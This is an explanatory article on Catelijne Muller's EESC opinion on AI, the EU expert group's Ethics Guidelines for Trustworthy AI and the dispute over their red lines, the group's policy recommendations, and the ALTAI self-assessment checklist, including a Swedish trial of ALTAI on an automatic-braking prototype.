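# Catelijne Muller, ALLAI and the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

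## Muller, ALLAI and the EU expert group, 2017 to 2018

Catelijne Muller is a Dutch lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). She is president and co-founder of ALLAI, an Amsterdam non-profit that promotes responsible AI. She was also one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), which advised the European Commission from June 2018 to July 2020. The Commission is the EU's executive and proposes its laws. In April 2019 the expert group published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), a voluntary text with seven requirements for AI systems, from human agency and oversight to accountability. It published recommendations to governments in June 2019 and a self-assessment questionnaire, ALTAI, in July 2020. Dutch insurers later based a binding code on the seven requirements, and the AI Act, the EU's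 binding law on AI, includes parts of the Guidelines.

Muller practised law in the Netherlands for more than 14 years before she turned to European policy, according to the OECD's short biography *Catelijne Muller*. She came to AI through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body whose members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. The EESC has no vote on legislation. The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments consult it but may disregard its advice. It can also issue an "own-initiative opinion" on a subject without being asked. One member, the rapporteur, drafts each opinion, and then a specialised section and the full committee vote on it. Muller belonged to the Workers' Group, which represents trade unions.

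### The 2017 opinion

The EESC decided in September 2016 to write an own-initiative opinion on AI, with Muller as rapporteur, and adopted it on 31 May 2017. The opinion's Polish text in the EU's Official Journal, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), records 159 votes in favour, three against and 14 abstentions.

The committee named 11 areas of concern: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, work, education and skills, equality and inclusion, law, governance and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence. It considered superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, important, but thought it was overshadowing debate about the other areas and about systems already in use, such as those that help to assess mortgage applications, accept insurance customers or direct the police.

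Muller and the committee wanted an ethical code for developing, deploying and using AI, so that systems stay compatible with human dignity, freedom, privacy and cultural and gender diversity. They also wanted standards for checking systems, and suggested a European certificate or label. On safety, the EESC considered both whether a system itself works reliably and withstands hackers, and whether it is safe in society, in unfamiliar or critical situations, and after it has continued to learn in use. It wanted only systems that meet specific requirements on both counts to enter service.

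Five American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) held most of the development platforms, data and know-how, so the committee also asked for a European infrastructure of open-source learning environments, real-life test sites and high-quality data sets. It asked governments, employers and unions to work out together which sectors of the labour market AI would affect, how much and how soon. It backed the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons.

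The most disputed point was whether robots should have legal personality. Parliament had proposed studying an "electronic personality" that would make robots liable for damage they caused. The committee rejected the idea in any form. Liability law prevents harm as well as compensating for it, because manufacturers who must pay for damage have a reason to avoid it. They would lose that reason if the liability moved to the robot. Defenders of the idea pointed out that limited companies are legal persons too. The committee answered that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That answer overlooks the purpose of limited liability, which is to protect owners from a company's debts, but the argument about manufacturers' incentives holds without it.

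### Human-in-command

The committee recommended a human-in-command approach to AI. The technology should be developed responsibly, safely and usefully, on the condition that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times", as the EESC's English press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, words it. Elsewhere, the opinion uses "human-in-command" mostly when discussing the workplace. It says workers should help develop the systems they will work with, so that they keep enough autonomy and control and still enjoy the job. The phrase also appears in the passage on superintelligence, directly after a mention of experts who want a kill switch for systems that escape control.

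In the same press release, Muller extended human-in-command beyond technical control. She said people should decide whether, when and how AI enters their daily lives, and which tasks they hand over to it. A doctor who can overrule a diagnostic program has technical control of it, but human-in-command in Muller's sense starts earlier, with whether patients and staff want a program to make that diagnosis at all. The opinion includes this idea without using the term. The committee wanted society to settle which decisions people may delegate to AI and which tasks they wish to keep doing themselves.

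By autumn 2018, Muller was calling the phrase her mantra of the past year and a half, in *Why Entire society needs to be involved in AI*. The principle puts "us" in charge but provides no procedure for settling who decides when a hospital board, its doctors and its patients disagree. Muller's answer is that all of society should take part, which shifts the difficulty without resolving it.

Muller came closer to a working rule while chairing the EESC's study group on AI from 2018 to 2020. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reported that she wanted the degree of risk to determine whether a human or a machine decides. A human would make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions, provided that a human could explain the reasons for them.

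### Did the opinion start the European debate?

On its website, in *Advocating Responsible AI Policies Worldwide*, ALLAI describes the 2017 text as "widely considered the 'inception report on AI' in Europe" and credits it with setting off the debate, the European AI strategy and the expert group.

The opinion's own evidence shows that the European discussion of AI was already under way. Muller and her colleagues cited a June 2016 survey by Parliament's technology-assessment panel, which listed 39 EU legal and policy texts that might need revising because of robotics and AI. They also responded to Parliament's recommendations on robotics law, which is where the dispute over electronic personality came from. The European Parliament's *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* had already called on developers to build in security and ethics from the outset.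 Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), a notice of the EESC's plenary debate, presented the committee as about to take a stance in an existing European discussion.

There is some evidence for ALLAI's claim about the strategy. On 9 March 2018 the Commission announced that it would set up an expert group. Muller said that month, as quoted in EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, that the announcement "fully took on board" what the EESC had requested nine months earlier: an ethical code, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws were fit for AI, and support for innovation. The strategy that followed in April, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), does overlap with these requests, as it provides for ethics guidelines and a review of liability and safety rules. One passage, on AI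 not being "just imposed on society" and on governments steering it together with employers, unions and civil society, closely resembles a paragraph in Muller's opinion.

The Commission gave a different account of the strategy's origins. It began with its own review of digital policy in May 2017. It then cited the European Council, the meeting of EU heads of state and government, which in October 2017 had invited it to "put forward a European approach to artificial intelligence". Next it mentioned Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" on robotics and, in the same sentence, added that the EESC "has also issued an opinion on the topic". For the ethics guidelines, the Commission planned to build on the work of its standing ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. It also named three outside models, including ten principles from a global trade-union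 federation, but did not include the EESC's opinion among them.

Official documents don't always credit the people who influenced them, so half a sentence doesn't prove that Muller's work had no effect. But nothing in the strategy supports the claim that her opinion led to it, and the Commission named a different trigger. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, also traces the strategy to the European Council's invitation. A fair description is that Muller wrote an early and unusually broad EU text on AI, when Parliament had concentrated on robots and civil law, and that several of its requests matched what the Commission later did.

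### The expert group

Applications opened on 9 March 2018 with the European Commission's *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Commission chose the members itself and announced them on 14 June, and the group first met on 27 June. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) counted 30 men and 22 women. Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW, Bayer, AXA and Santander all had people in the group, as did the European consumer organisation BEUC and the EESC. The group also included academics in ethics, law, computer science and engineering, as well as trade unionists and other representatives of civil society. According to Smuha, the Commission included industry because companies would have to apply the voluntary guidelines and it wanted their practical experience. Critics later said that industry dominated the group.

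The group's mandate was to write ethics guidelines for practitioners, meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or professionally use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states. ALTAI was not a separate item at this stage; it grew out of an assessment list in the Guidelines' last chapter. The group also had to steer the European AI Alliance, a forum that anyone could join to comment on the group's work. The timetable was tight, with a first draft of the guidelines due by the end of 2018, a revised version in March 2019 and the recommendations before the summer. Members of the group were among those who complained about it.

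Companies, governments and campaigners had already produced plenty of ethics principles for AI. According to Smuha, this was a problem because a company selling across the single market could not tell which list to follow, and most lists stopped at abstractions. The Commission therefore wanted one European framework that also included practical steps developers could take to protect human autonomy or make a system transparent.

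A Commission expert group gives advice and has no power to make law, so nothing the group produced could bind anyone. EU legislation normally needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The Commission had also asked for voluntary guidelines. Smuha therefore considers complaints to the group about their non-binding character "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed". She has a point that they were wrongly addressed, because the Commission chose to begin with ethics and the decision on whether legislation would follow was also the Commission's. In its April strategy, the Commission had kept that possibility open, writing that self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks" while public authorities had to make sure that the legal framework fitted EU values and fundamental rights.

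### The launch of ALLAI

Three of the expert group's 52 members were Dutch: Muller, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. In October 2018, less than four months after the group's first meeting, the three launched ALLAI Nederland on the main stage of World Summit AI, a technology conference in Amsterdam. Muller's *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI* gives the date as Thursday 10 October, but that Thursday was the 11th, the date she had announced beforehand.

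The founders presented ALLAI as the first national alliance in Europe to bring together everyone with a stake in AI. Muller listed policymakers, industry, employers and unions, consumers, NGOs, schools, care institutions and academics. ALLAI put into practice the argument of the EESC's 2017 opinion that business could not handle AI's problems alone. The Dutch alliance was already talking to the Commission and other European parties about chapters in every European country.

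A grant from SIDN Fund, whose theme for 2018 was responsible AI, helped ALLAI get started. Its first steps included a website, an advisory panel and a first event, according to SIDN's interview with Muller, *ALLAI makes responsible artificial intelligence the norm*. In the interview, given soon after the Guidelines came out, Muller said that organisations welcomed them but "aren't really sure how to put it into practice". ALLAI had by then developed a programme to help them do so.

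The founders were therefore offering help with a text they had helped to write. They knew the material as few outsiders could, but they also had an interest in its success, so ALLAI's own statements about its part in the Guidelines should be read with some caution.

### Muller's part in the drafting

ALLAI's statements about its founders' role do not quite agree. Its website calls them "co-rapporteurs" of the Guidelines and of ALTAI. Its entry in the EU's lobbying register as of October 2020, preserved in LobbyFacts' *Stichting ALLAI Nederland*, lists the three as co-rapporteurs of "Deliverables 1, 2 and 3", which also include the policy recommendations. Both versions come from ALLAI, and neither includes details of which of the three women drafted what. The title is best taken as ALLAI's own account of their role until a document from the expert group or the Commission confirms it.

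Muller was certainly a member of the group, and a co-rapporteur would have done much of the writing. But that title means less here than it did at the EESC, where she was the sole rapporteur. According to Smuha, the whole group reworked the text over nine meetings and many online exchanges, and a small legal task force went through the draft to separate law from ethics. The rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. None did, although a notice on the first page of the Guidelines states that members do not necessarily agree with everything in them.

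A reader also cannot tell who wrote a passage from the interests it seems to serve. In a January 2019 position paper, for instance, the EESC asked that the Guidelines cover the use of AI to hire, assess and monitor employees (EESC 2019). The committee raised this trade-union concern from outside the group, although its own AI rapporteur was a member. Smuha recalls that on the most controversial points, the members often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society.

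## The Ethics Guidelines and the dispute over red lines, 2018 to 2019

The text the expert group adopted in March 2019 has three chapters, each more concrete than the last. In the first, the group derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights. In the second, it turned the principles into seven requirements for AI systems. The third lists questions under each requirement, which developers and organisations that use AI can answer about their own systems.

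### From rights to requirements

The rights come from the EU Treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group chose five families of rights: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality and non-discrimination, and the rights of citizens in their dealings with public authorities. According to Smuha, starting from rights helped 52 people with very different views of ethics find common ground.

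Moving from rights to principles takes more interpretation than deduction. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives the example that because every human being has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which requires enough information to give informed consent. The members conceded that the example makes the process look more linear than it is, since values often come before rights or principles.

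Respect for human autonomy, the first of the four principles, means that people keep control over their own decisions and that nobody uses AI to coerce, deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, with special care for vulnerable people. Fairness means distributing benefits and burdens justly, avoiding unfair bias, and letting people contest decisions and obtain redress. Explicability means that organisations are open about what a system is for and what it can do, and that they explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected.

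The seven requirements, as the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) presents them, are:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, withstands attacks and has a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after the quality of its data and controls who has access.
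4. Transparency: the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and developers consider its effects on society and the environment.
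7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people can obtain redress.

The group distinguished three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The group thought this was often impossible or undesirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation. With a human in command, which was Muller's idea, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when, how and whether to use it. A system needs more testing and stricter governance when people have less oversight of it.

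### Following a hiring program through the text

If a developer trains software to rank job applicants by their CVs using an employer's past hiring decisions, and managers used to favour men, the software may learn to do the same. The right at stake is non-discrimination, and the corresponding principle is fairness. Fairness leads to the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and also to accountability, since a rejected applicant needs some means of redress. Transparency matters too, because an applicant can hardly contest a ranking that nobody can explain.

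The third chapter then lists questions for the developer, including whether it has a procedure for avoiding unfair bias in the data and the algorithm, whether the data represent the people concerned, and whether it has tested the system on particular groups. The employer also has to choose a form of oversight. A recruiter could review every ranking, or the program could sort applications while staff monitor the overall results. The employer could also decide not to use software to rank people at all, which is a human-in-command decision.

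The principles can conflict. The developer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether the program disadvantages ethnic minorities. Fairness is a reason to collect that information, but prevention of harm is a reason not to, because the group linked privacy to that principle and a leak could hurt the applicants. The group had already noted this tension between correcting bias and protecting privacy in its December draft.

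Under the final text, the developer should identify the interests and values involved, acknowledge the trade-off openly and assess its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. It should also document the reasons for its choice, answer for that choice and keep reviewing it. The developer might, for instance, ask a sample of applicants to volunteer the information and keep the answers away from recruiters. If there is no ethically acceptable option, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group added that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests.

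This procedure does not rank the principles, so two employers could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about ethnicity data. The lawyer Molavi Vasse'i (2019), replying to Smuha in the same law journal in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, went too far in complaining that the group provided no guidance on resolving conflicts. But the procedure does leave the decision with the organisation that wants to use the system, and Molavi Vasse'i's larger worry was that the more powerful side usually wins such conflicts, at the expense of citizens. Molavi Vasse'i would have preferred to rely directly on human rights law, where lawyers have an established method for reconciling competing rights.

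EU data-protection law restricts the employer's collection of data on ethnicity, but the Guidelines do not explain how to comply. Although lawfulness is one of the three components of Trustworthy AI, the group wrote guidance only on the other two, ethics and robustness. It assumed that organisations already obey the law and stated that nothing in the text is legal advice. An employer could therefore answer every question in the third chapter conscientiously and still break employment or data-protection law.

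### What changed after the December draft

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments over the next six weeks. In the draft, Trustworthy AI had two components: technical robustness and "ethical purpose", which combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles. Many commenters objected that this confused law with ethics. Such confusion could lead a company to present obeying the law as an ethical achievement, or to treat a legal duty as optional. The group therefore split ethical purpose into lawful AI and ethical AI, and kept robustness as the third component.

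The draft also had five principles, which the group had taken from AI4People, a project that adapted four principles of medical ethics to AI and added explicability. The group dropped one of them, beneficence, or "do good", from the final text. Smuha lists the inclusion of beneficence among the most controversial points in the group.

The group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined privacy with data governance, robustness with safety, accessible design with non-discrimination, and human oversight with respect for human autonomy. Societal and environmental well-being was a new requirement, though much of its content had appeared in the draft under beneficence and the prevention of harm.

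Some changes came directly from the consultation. In December the group had written that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs and advised developers to bring in an ethics expert. Commenters wanted more help, so the group added the procedure that the hiring example illustrates. Commenters also found the draft's aim of Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because a system can affect Europeans wherever it was built.

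On contested uses, the draft contained one flat prohibition, in its chapter on rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." A few pages later, the group was more lenient about the same practice. It wrote that large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate or violates fundamental rights. The final text dropped the prohibition and kept the lenient passage, but the group extended its warning about scoring to private companies.

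The final text is also firmer on autonomous weapons in one respect, because the group removed the draft's argument that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. Both versions support a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for negotiations on a binding international ban.

### The red lines

The best evidence about how the group handled these uses comes from members who spoke to the press. The journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed several of them for *No red lines* when the Guidelines came out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association in the group, said he and Urs Bergmann were originally asked to define red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Bergmann came from industry, where he developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando.

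Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list of red lines. It included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and systems that conceal that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and describes the contested uses as "critical concerns".

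Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, supported this account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology-industry association DigitalEurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the article does not include the industry's side.

Part of the softening happened before the public consultation began. The group's draft of 18 December already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under it, the members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how far the listed uses of AI were a cause for concern, and asked the public for its views.

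Metzinger complained, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". This is wrong as a statement about principles, because the group called human dignity absolute and wrote that a system with no acceptable trade-off should not go ahead. His case is much stronger for specific uses of AI. Concealed AI conflicts with the transparency requirement, under which people must know that they are dealing with a machine, but the group ruled out neither facial recognition nor citizen scoring as such. A police force considering facial recognition would therefore have to decide for itself whether its plan is acceptable, whereas a red line would have settled the matter in advance. Pressure for firm limits continued after April 2019, in the group's own Recommendations and later in the AI Act, which prohibits certain practices.

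### How much influence did industry have?

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members. Including industry associations brought the total to 26, half the group. They also counted four ethics specialists and ten representatives of consumer and civil-rights groups. Pachl pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: through its AI expert Markus Noga, through DigitalEurope, and through the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Molavi Vasse'i later gave almost the same figures and examples, probably drawn from the same reporting rather than a separate count.

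Smuha answers that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. This is a good reply to the charge that industry dictated the text, but a weaker one to the charge that industry kept something out, because a few determined opponents can block a ban under consensus. Even in a simple majority vote, the other 26 members could not have defeated a united industry side.

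Industry was not behind every deletion. The draft's subsection on long-term risks covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them) and AI that improves itself without supervision. Metzinger considered such scenarios very unlikely but wanted the group to take them seriously. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and ALLAI's co-founder Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. In the final text the examples appear only in a footnote, with the remark that many consider them unrealistic. According to Smuha, members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting.

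That episode fits Smuha's recollection that the deepest disagreements often cut across stakeholder groups. But her examples are the long-term risks and the principle of beneficence, and she does not say how members divided over facial recognition, scoring or weapons. On those uses, Metzinger and Pachl, who came from different organisations, both blame industry, and nobody from the other side contradicts them in these accounts. It is reasonable to believe that industry members got the term removed, but we do not know how many members outside industry would have accepted the original list.

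### Ethics washing

More broadly, Metzinger accused companies of ethics washing, which he described as taking part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws that would disrupt their business. He thought politicians sometimes did the same. His opinion piece for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, described the debate as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". A year later he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been a "fig leaf". By then they were mainly angry with the Commission for publishing its plans for AI policy without waiting for the group's final results.

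In November 2018 the group suspended its discussions on legislation, a delay of the kind Metzinger described, because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready in time. Klöver and Fanta noted that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But a very tight timetable would explain the suspension equally well, so the suspension is not evidence that anyone planned the delay.

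Smuha, who as the group's coordinator had a stake in its reputation, defended the Guidelines by arguing that law and ethics are both necessary and neither is sufficient. She argued that laws can lag behind technology and that some questions do not suit legislation. Ethical guidance can help in the meantime and inform later rules. She also noted that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing several of them with AI in mind, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The group could also advise on binding law in its Recommendations, and it stated in both versions of the Guidelines that it did not mean to replace or deter regulation.

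These are good arguments against the claim that the Guidelines were designed as a substitute for law. They do not answer Metzinger's point about motives, since a company can support a voluntary text in the hope that legislators will be less keen to act, whatever the disclaimer on page three says. Metzinger wanted universities and civil society to take the ethics debate back from industry, and he also wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". He and Smuha were closer on the need for both ethics and law than the tone of the dispute suggests.

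### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also called the guidelines' central concept, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He worried that robust, reliable AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

Others raised the same objection in the consultation, so the group added a paragraph. According to Smuha, it makes clear that the term refers to the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use a system, as well as to the system itself. This resolves the conceptual problem but makes trustworthiness much harder to assess. The third chapter is a self-assessment, and an employer that can test whether hiring software is accurate is still poorly placed to judge its own trustworthiness. In their 2020 article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh still saw fundamental conceptual problems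 with calling a technology trustworthy, but they praised the Commission for continuing to emphasise the idea.

### "The best in the world"

Metzinger nevertheless called the Guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", though a compromise "of which I am not proud", and said the United States and China had nothing comparable. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quoted another passage in which Metzinger called the legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of principles "at least acceptable". Metzinger thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Haggstrom agreed, but he was not neutral, since he had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final version.

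Klöver and Fanta criticized the process but found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes, which mostly went no further than words like transparency and responsibility. Their example was assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it.

Muller was much happier with the result than Metzinger was. In ALLAI's *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day*, she said that European industry, science and civil society had together set the standard for ethical AI, which she called "unprecedented and quite phenomenal". She did not mention the red lines, so the statement does not show her position on them. Her 2017 opinion for the EESC had backed a ban on autonomous weapons, but it predates the expert group. In the same press release, Dignum praised the Guidelines for their "concrete practical handles", which organisations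 were about to test by piloting the questions in the third chapter.

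## The policy recommendations and the ALTAI checklist, 2019 to 2020

On 26 June 2019 the expert group published its Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations) and opened a public trial of the questions in the Guidelines' third chapter. The trial led to ALTAI a year later. The Recommendations were for the EU and its member states, which could turn them into law, while ALTAI was for organisations that develop, buy or use AI.

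### What the group asked governments to do

The European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of recommendations at 33. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* puts it at more than 100, presumably because ALLAI counted the separate measures under each heading. WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the four main areas as people and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research. Other chapters deal with data and computing infrastructure, skills, regulation and funding.

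The group was much firmer on some subjects than on others. ALLAI's summary of 15 "eye-catching" recommendations includes calls to "ban" mass scoring of individuals, "refrain from" mass surveillance, "counter" commercial surveillance, and "monitor and restrict" automated lethal weapons. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive also used "ban" for scoring, but "consider" for certifying AI systems.

The group went further on scoring than it had in the Guidelines, but its wording on surveillance is less strict. In ALLAI's summary, governments should refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance" and from "unjustified" tracking through biometric recognition, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. A police force that wants facial recognition can therefore argue that its plan is proportionate and justified. Some news coverage missed this difference. A report reproduced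 in Access Now's *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance say experts* describes the group as recommending a ban on both scoring and mass surveillance.

The recommendation to "monitor and restrict" weapons is weaker than the ban that Muller's EESC opinion had backed in 2017, though it also covers cyberweapons. The group was firmer about AI that passes for human. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reported that the group wanted "mandatory self-identification", which would require anyone deploying such a system to disclose that it is not a person.

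ALLAI's summary brings back the term "red lines", which industry members had reportedly kept out of the Guidelines. It leaves them undefined and recommends that governments define them in dialogue with stakeholders.

The group favoured a risk-based approach to new legislation, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. For especially risky AI it added the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before they have proof of harm. It wanted the EU to map and evaluate its existing laws on AI before adopting new ones. Like the EESC before it, the group advised against legal personality for robots.

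Press summaries cover investment in less detail. The group identified research areas that needed funding, and wanted governments to pay for tools that detect bias in their own decisions. The Commission also expected public authorities to influence the market by buying Trustworthy AI.

Even the proposed scoring ban was only advice, which was part of the complaint from Access Now, a digital-rights organisation whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the group. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the proposal but objected that the document's overriding aim was to get companies and governments to adopt as much AI as possible, as soon as possible. Hidvegi wanted "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead.

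### Veale's critique

Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, criticised the document in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020) found "significant deficits" in how the group framed the problems, whom it represented and what expertise it had, and in its neglect of power and infrastructure. *Publications*, the annotated list on Veale's website, also mentions "pervasive technosolutionism" (the habit of treating social problems as ones technology can fix) and a reluctance to talk about funding for regulators.

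The seven requirements largely do not address power, because an organisation applies them to one system at a time. A food-delivery platform, for example, could rank restaurants with software that is accurate, well explained and free of ethnic bias, and still use the ranking to dictate terms to restaurants that have no other way to reach customers.

The Recommendations partly address corporate power. According to ALLAI's summary, the group wanted authorities to counter commercial surveillance and to consider a company's data advantages when assessing its market power under competition law, though considering them would not oblige authorities to act.

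On representation, Smuha defended the Guidelines by saying that the group worked by consensus. Consensus within the group does little for people who had no seat in it, and Access Now also called for a more diverse set of stakeholders. Veale's point about regulators is the hardest to answer, because a ban on scoring needs an authority with enough staff to detect it. None of ALLAI's 15 highlights concerns regulators' budgets, but they are only a selection, and the full document may discuss them.

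### From the pilot to ALTAI

The trial of the checklist ran until 1 December 2019 and involved more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could fill in an online survey or share their experience through the European AI Alliance. According to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, the survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people, and the expert group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of DataEthics.eu, was a member of the expert group.

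Participants wanted improvements in four areas: how feasible the list was to complete, its content, its structure, and its relation to existing rules and good practice. According to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI responded by shortening the list, removing overlapping questions and cutting adjectives that people could interpret in different ways. The group also added jumps so that users can skip questions that their earlier answers make irrelevant.

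The group also separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly. An employer using the new list can see which questions concern legal duties but still needs a lawyer to find out whether it meets them.

The group presented ALTAI on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. Barry O'Sullivan and his team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built the tool, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review by Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*.

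### Filling in the list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a mixed team complete the checklist. Suggested members include the system's designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-end staff who will work with the system. Members may come from outside the organisation.

The team should first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. For the CV-ranking program from the previous section, the team would consider whether it might discriminate against protected groups and whether the employer needs a formal data-protection assessment. The team then works through seven sections, one for each requirement. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions, and many have follow-ups.

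Each section is divided into subsections. The fairness section, for instance, has subsections on unfair bias, accessibility and stakeholder participation. The one on bias includes the familiar question of whether the data represent the people concerned, followed by further questions, including one about monitoring the system for bias throughout its life.

Some of the checklist's questions are about the system and others are about the organisation. The transparency section includes "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?", and the section on societal well-being includes "Does the AI system impact human work and work arrangements?" The oversight section includes a question about a "stop" button or another safe way to abort an operation.

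The web tool uses colour to distinguish three kinds of question. The organisation describes its system in the questions on a white background, and its answers to the blue questions can produce recommendations. In the questions in red text, it rates its own compliance with the relevant requirement. At the end, the tool generates a list of recommendations and a spider diagram, which has one axis for each of the seven requirements and shows higher scores further from the centre.

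The instructions set no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers. The results are confidential, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The scores are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement". An employer that showed its diagram to rejected applicants as proof of fairness would be using it for a purpose the group expressly ruled out.

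### A test on emergency braking

Eight researchers and engineers in Sweden applied ALTAI to a real development project soon after it came out. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) reports their assessment of SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car automatically to avoid hitting a pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends a camera image to a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians. If the network finds one, the car brakes. A separate "safety cage" rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

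Two authors drafted the assessment from SMIRK's documentation, and two others revised it with them, adding an ethical perspective. The remaining four then checked it from an industrial point of view. The prototype was real, but the company answering the questions was an invented car-parts supplier, so many of the answers describe what such a supplier would do, such as train its staff in fairness or hire outside auditors.

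Most of the checklist was relevant, including every question on technical robustness, safety, privacy and data governance, and the questions on tracing decisions and avoiding bias. The team planned to include elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children when deciding what data to collect, since a network trained on few examples of wheelchairs may fail to recognise their users on the road. The team complained, however, that one question required a definition of fairness without offering any to choose from.

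The paper sets aside the questions on telling users that they are dealing with a machine, unhealthy attachment to a system, and accessible interfaces, because SMIRK communicates with the rest of the car and the carmaker designs what the driver sees. It also sets aside the entire section on societal and environmental well-being, and a question on redress because the driver remains responsible.

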